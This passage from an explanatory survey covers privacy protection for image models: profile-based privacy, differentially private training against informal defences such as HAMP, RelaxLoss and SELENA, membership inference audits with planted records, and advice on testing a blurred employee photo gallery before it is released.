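This argument treats the angles as fixed, although the method draws them at random. Its conclusion still holds for random angles because, according to the paper, the rotations never change the sum of the squared pixel values. A dark photograph and a bright one have different sums, so no choice of angles can give them the same result, and an attacker can tell them apart by adding up the squares. Taking only part of the result or rescaling it may hide the sum, but neither step comes with a guarantee.

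They also trained a face classifier on photographs of 57 Korean influencers. Its F1 score was 60.0% on ordinary pictures and 34.5% after strong rotations, which is far above guessing. When they added DP noise, the rotations only made the pictures less useful. With ε = 5, the score was 41.9% for noise alone and 30.5% for noise after a weak rotation. In all these tests, they set the noise by assuming that the private information can change the picture by 255 in total. That is the change when one pixel goes from black to white, so their ε protects a single pixel rather than a whole face.

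### Hiding among similar people

Differential privacy guarantees more than the auditor needs. She wants readers to be unable to tell employee 217 from a reasonable number of colleagues, but the picture can still reveal that the employee is not a bald man of 60. Mahloujifar and colleagues developed a definition for this purpose by adapting an existing idea called profile-based privacy.

Each person k has a distribution P(k) over all possible photographs of them, from different angles and in different light. The researchers compare two people by the Rényi divergence between their distributions, which is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The parameter α sets how much weight rare photographs receive. A method of obscuring faces is private if, after it is applied, each person's distribution has a divergence of at most ε from those of at least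 N other people. Like Newton and colleagues' averaged faces, this hides each person in a group.

Mahloujifar and colleagues proved four propositions about how obscuring pictures changes the divergence:

1. A transformation that someone can reverse exactly leaves it unchanged. Gaussian blur at full precision is one, so it makes no two people harder to tell apart.
2. Replacing the face with a solid colour reduces it to zero, because everyone's picture becomes the same.
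3. Pixelation reduces it or leaves it unchanged. It does nothing if one person's pictures are always black and the other's always white, but it helps when the difference lies in fine detail.
4. Pixelation with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ limits it to αW²/σ², where W measures the average distance between the two people's photographs when each is paired with its best match.

The fourth proposition is too strong as stated. Suppose each photograph of two people is reduced to a single block, with brightness from 0 to 1. The first person's block is always 0, and the second person's is 0 in 99% of photographs and 1 in the rest. Then W² is 0.01. With α = 2 and σ = 0.04, the proposition limits the divergence to 12.5, but the true value is about 616. The limit fails because the rare photographs add little to the average distance but greatly increase the divergence. Replacing W with the largest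 distance between paired photographs, instead of the average, makes the limit valid but much weaker.

Unlike ε in DP, the privacy in this definition depends on who is in the set. The same pixelation may hide employee 217 among 30 colleagues who look like her but leave the only red-haired man at the company exposed. Mahloujifar and colleagues accept that this means nobody can prove that a method's guarantee holds for every group of people.

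The definition also protects only the identity of the person in the photograph, so someone who has the originals could still find the one that matches. To calculate N and ε for her gallery, the auditor would need to know how each employee looks across many photographs, but the company has only four of each person.

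## At equal accuracy, do informal defences protect as well as differential privacy?

Suppose the company has two versions of its drink-detecting camera, one trained with heavy augmentation and the other with DP-SGD at ε = 1. Only the second has a privacy guarantee, but the first makes fewer mistakes, and every attack the company has tried on it has failed. Many developers would install the first. To know whether they are right, the company would have to compare it with an equally accurate DP model, and few published studies have made such a comparison.

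### The price of a guarantee

Informal defences are popular because differentially private training lowers accuracy and takes longer. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) puts the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 60% for ε = 1, compared with more than 99% without privacy. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) lists 82.5% as the best result at ε = 8 without extra training images. On ImageNet the best was 39.2%, also at ε = 8. Each pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long as in ordinary training, because the program has to clip a separate gradient for every image. When Bao and Bindschaedler tested 11 recent improvements to private training on new datasets and networks, only seven fully matched their reported gains.

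Developers can recover much of the accuracy lost to differential privacy by training first on public pictures, which need no protection. That raises CIFAR-10 accuracy at ε = 1 to about 95%. But Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, found that progress on CIFAR-10 does not carry over to medical images. One large public model labelled 99.75% of CIFAR-10 correctly without training on it, so private training could add little. On EyePACS, a collection of retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, the same model did no better than guessing.

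A network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained with differential privacy (DP) on EyePACS scored 69.3% at ε = 1 and 80.8% at ε = 8, where guessing scores 50%. The same network scored 83.6% without DP, and the best published result without DP is 95.1%. Averaging gradients over several altered copies of each picture, which helped on CIFAR-10, mostly lowered the scores on EyePACS.

Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, report much higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, 82.96% at ε = 1 and 88.17% at ε = 4. These figures are not comparable with those for DP-SGD because the method protects only the pictures and treats the labels as public. In the company's case, the labels "sober" and "drunk" are among the things employees would most want to hide. The method adds noise to the model's output probabilities, but the weight updates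 also depend directly on the picture, so this noise alone does not make the finished weights private.

### How a comparison can flatter a defence

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) reports that published comparisons often use old attacks or fail to adapt a good attack to the defence, for example by testing an augmented model only on the original photograph.

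The papers behind the informal defences that Aerni and colleagues examined also compared them with badly tuned DP models. None used a DP baseline with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. According to Mokhtari and colleagues, an earlier team raised the accuracy of private training on CIFAR-10 from 50.8% to 79.7% through tuning such as better normalisation, larger batches and averaged augmentations.

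The third fault is reporting the attacker's average accuracy. Suppose a test covers 1,000 people, half of whom were in the training set. An attacker can tell with certainty whether ten of them were in it, perhaps because their selfies are unusual, and guesses at random for the other 990. On average the attacker gets 10 + 495 = 505 answers right, or 50.5%. That is barely better than guessing, even though those ten people have no protection.

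Counting the members flagged at a low false positive rate helps, but it can hide the same harm. If all ten exposed people are members, the attacker can flag those ten, 2% of the 500 members, with no false positives. Adding 9,000 people whom the model protects perfectly, again half of them members, lowers the attacker's accuracy to 50.05% and the share of members flagged to 0.2%, but the same ten people are as exposed as before.

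With real data, too, the average risk can be low while the risk to some pictures is high. Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10 with no defence, to measure the risk to each picture separately. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the LiRA attack flagged 4% of members on average, but it flagged the most exposed picture in 99.9% of the models trained on it. The pictures most at risk had wrong labels, such as people labelled "truck", or showed something unusual, such as a boat on land.

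### Five defences and one test

Training 20,000 models for every defence is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues planted vulnerable records instead. They chose 500 pictures and altered them to resemble the most exposed ones. For an ordinary classifier, they gave the pictures random wrong labels, which a model can get right only by memorising them because it cannot work them out from other pictures. They put each picture into the training data of half of 64 models, then used LiRA, or an attack adapted to the defence, to guess which models had trained on it. Each picture was absent from 32 models, which gives 16,000 guesses about non-members, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means 16 mistakes.

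Researchers tested five informal defences on CIFAR-10. For each defence with a privacy setting, they chose the most protective value that kept accuracy at 88% or more.

HAMP trains a model on softened labels, then replaces its output probabilities with random ones that keep the same ranking, which defeats attacks that rely on confidence. Aerni and colleagues instead queried the model on 18 flipped and shifted copies of each picture and recorded only whether each predicted label was right, much as Choquette-Choo and colleagues had done.

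RelaxLoss raises the training loss again whenever it falls below a chosen level. LiRA needed no changes to break it.

SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns about each picture only from the models that did not train on it. The proof behind this considers one picture at a time, so Aerni and colleagues looked at pairs of pictures. If a wrongly labelled picture has a near-copy elsewhere in the data, the models that trained on the first picture tend to give the wrong label to the second, and the final model learns that label from them. Planting such pairs raised the attack's success from 13.8% to 52.7%. CIFAR-10 contains natural examples, including a bird that closely resembles another bird labelled "airplane".

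The fourth defence is self-supervised learning, in which a network learns without labels to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture. Developers then add a simple classifier on top. Augmentation itself creates the leak, because the outputs for two altered copies are more alike if the picture was in the training set. Since the network trains without labels, the planted records were ImageNet pictures that did not belong in the dataset, rather than mislabelled ones. The attack needs access to the network beneath the classifier.

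The last is data-free distillation, the method the company considered for its cheaper door camera.

| Defence | Accuracy | Members flagged, ordinary test | Planted members flagged, adapted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.00% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.60% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA | 92.88% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised, SimCLR version | 88.11% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo version | 88.41% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
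| Data-free distillation | 91.84% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | 88.29% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 10⁸ | 91.12% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for still higher accuracy | 91.79% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
| None | 94.10% | 13.4% | 100% |

All flagged shares are measured at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Data-free distillation leaked the least of the five in the ordinary test but the second most in the adapted one. The generated pictures passed the planted wrong labels from one model to the other, even though none of the planted pictures was among them.

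At similar accuracy, DP-SGD leaked about a tenth as much as HAMP, the best of the five informal defences. The 91% version of DP-SGD also leaked far less than any of the five, though SELENA and data-free distillation were more accurate. At the highest accuracies, DP-SGD loses this advantage. The version tuned for 91.79% leaked more than SELENA, which was a point more accurate. However, the attack on SELENA succeeds only when the planted picture's near-copy is also in the training data, which was true half the time. When Aerni and colleagues always included the near-copy, the attack found nearly every planted picture.

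They suspect that no defence can do well at that level without public data. Vitaly Feldman, a privacy researcher, proved in 2020 that when data contains many rare examples, the most accurate classifiers have to memorise some labels.

The bottom row is the most relevant to augmentation, because the undefended model was trained on randomly flipped and shifted pictures, as most image models are, and the attack detected every planted record. Heavier augmentation might protect better, but the low rate that Rahmani and colleagues measured for four combined methods is an average, so the attack could still find a few dozen people every time.

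### Why a worthless epsilon still helped

The formal guarantees of these DP-SGD models are practically meaningless. Even ε = 8 rules out almost no membership attack, and at ε = 3,000 the factor e^ε has 1,303 digits. Aerni and colleagues deliberately gave up a meaningful guarantee, since the informal defences have none either, and treated DP-SGD as another informal defence.

Capping gradients and adding noise limit what the model learns from each picture, regardless of how strong the proven guarantee is. A wrongly labelled picture usually has a very long gradient because the model keeps predicting a different label, and the cap shortens the longest gradients most. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports that capping without noise substantially weakened the attack but also lowered accuracy.

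The proof also assumes a much stronger attacker than the one in the test. According to Modi and colleagues, the standard calculation of ε holds even against someone who sees the weights after every training step and can choose a record's gradient freely. Aerni and colleagues' attacker had only the finished model, and the planted pictures were of a kind that occurs naturally.

Developers should not rely on that difference. Modi and colleagues cite earlier audits that measured leakage within about 30% of the formal limit. Some of those audits had access only to the final model and a picture planted in the training set. Leakage may come closer to the worst case than it did for CIFAR-10's outliers if a person's photograph happens to be especially vulnerable, or if an attacker can add pictures to the training data.

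### New results since 2024

Modi and colleagues rebuilt HAMP and the attack on it and got the same 28.5%. They then ran that attack on their own defence, which scores every picture by the largest entry in its gradient after each pass through the data and permanently drops the highest scorers in each category. In their main experiments, this removed up to a tenth of the training set. Without DP noise, the attack flagged 0.95% of planted pictures at a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

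That is the best result for an informal defence under this kind of test, but the attack was built for HAMP, and the planted pictures had wrong labels, which the filter looks for. The paper reports no accuracy for this run, so the result does not show whether the defence protects as well as differential privacy at equal accuracy.

Modi and colleagues tried to beat the filter in their DP experiments by adjusting a planted picture so that its gradient would stay below the threshold. The filter still removed it, but took up to about 17 of 100 passes instead of about six. Attackers who could set gradients directly broke the filter by planting two groups of records that cancelled each other out until the filter removed one group. Developers can prevent that by computing every gradient themselves.

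The filter can also run inside DP-SGD without weakening its guarantee, because each picture's score depends on the other pictures only through the private model. In one test at a formal ε of 10, the filter reduced the leakage that an audit could detect from an ε of 2.93 to zero and lowered accuracy from 71.02% to 70.86%. The filter protects by deleting pictures, so the people with the most unusual photographs contribute least to the model. Modi and colleagues found that the effect on minority groups was mild when the groups were large enough or the filter dropped few pictures.

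Brännvall, Adomaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project*, also concentrate on the most exposed records, which they identify with LiRA. They then add noise to these records' gradients or give them less weight in training. They report that the risk fell at least tenfold on CIFAR-10 with no loss of accuracy. Protecting one layer of exposed people can expose the next, however, which Carlini and colleagues (2022) called the "privacy onion effect". A test that follows only the protected records would miss this.

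Researchers have only partly changed how they test defences. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) audits RelaxLoss and DP-SGD using planted records on accurate models. But *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) still compares defences using two simple attacks and average scores. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) ranks a new defence first on CIFAR-10 by its own combined score. Its five baselines include HAMP, RelaxLoss and SELENA, which all failed the 2024 test, but do not include DP-SGD.

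Newer attacks have not made much progress against DP-SGD. In the *Cascading and Proxy* tests, the best of nine attacks flagged 0.24% of members at 0.1% false alarms. *DIME* (2026) attacks diffusion models trained on celebrity faces. Without DP, five attacks flagged 10.2% to 22.4% of members at 1% false alarms, and with ε at 1, 4 or 10 they flagged at most 1.8%. The guarantee was per photograph, so the experiment kept all of a person's photographs on the same side of the split between members and non-members. Both results are averages, so they measure the risk to the most exposed person less well than a test with planted records would.

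### Testing an altered picture before release

The auditor can hold her blurred gallery to the same standard. She should start by listing who might attack it and what each attacker would have, from a stranger with only the gallery to a colleague with the staff directory. Someone with the door camera's weights hardly needs the gallery, so the company has to secure the model first. She should assume every attacker knows which program she used and its settings.

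Next she prepares a recognition attack using staff photographs that a colleague could get, blurred the same way as the gallery. She tests it on the gallery in the file format she will publish, because Zhai and colleagues' results changed completely when they compressed the pictures. If the blur is heavy, she should also try a face generator adapted to the same photographs.

The test needs realistic lists of candidates, such as all 500 employees or the twelve who fit a caption like "night shift, Leeds depot". Random guessing would be right 0.2% of the time on the first list and 8.3% on the second, and she should report those figures beside her results.

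She then repeats the attack, with a fresh random start each time, and counts how often it correctly identifies each employee. She should report the results for the most exposed employees, without their names, as well as the average. Twenty failures in a row are weak evidence of safety, because an attack that succeeds 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing twenty times in a row. She can also add a few volunteers with distinctive faces as planted records. If the attack cannot identify them even under a light blur, it is faulty, and its failures on the staff are little evidence that they are protected.

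She should keep the code and date the results. According to Brännvall and colleagues, the EDPB's opinion on AI models stresses documenting such measures and regularly checking that they still work. The company can retest a model and withdraw it if a better attack appears, but it cannot recall a published picture.

Before publishing, she compares including the gallery with leaving it out. If a sentence giving the share of faces that software matched would convince readers equally well, the pictures only add risk. She can't use differential privacy as a compromise, because noise strong enough to protect a whole face would leave nothing to see.

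For the drink-detecting camera, the company can tune DP-SGD until the resulting model is as accurate as the one trained with augmentation, plant the same wrongly labelled selfies in the training data of both, and install whichever model exposes the planted records less. Because it has only a few dozen real selfies, it can plant just one or two per training run without distorting the model. Measuring a false alarm rate of 0.1% then takes thousands of runs, so a small company may have to settle for measuring a rate of 1%, which takes a few hundred.
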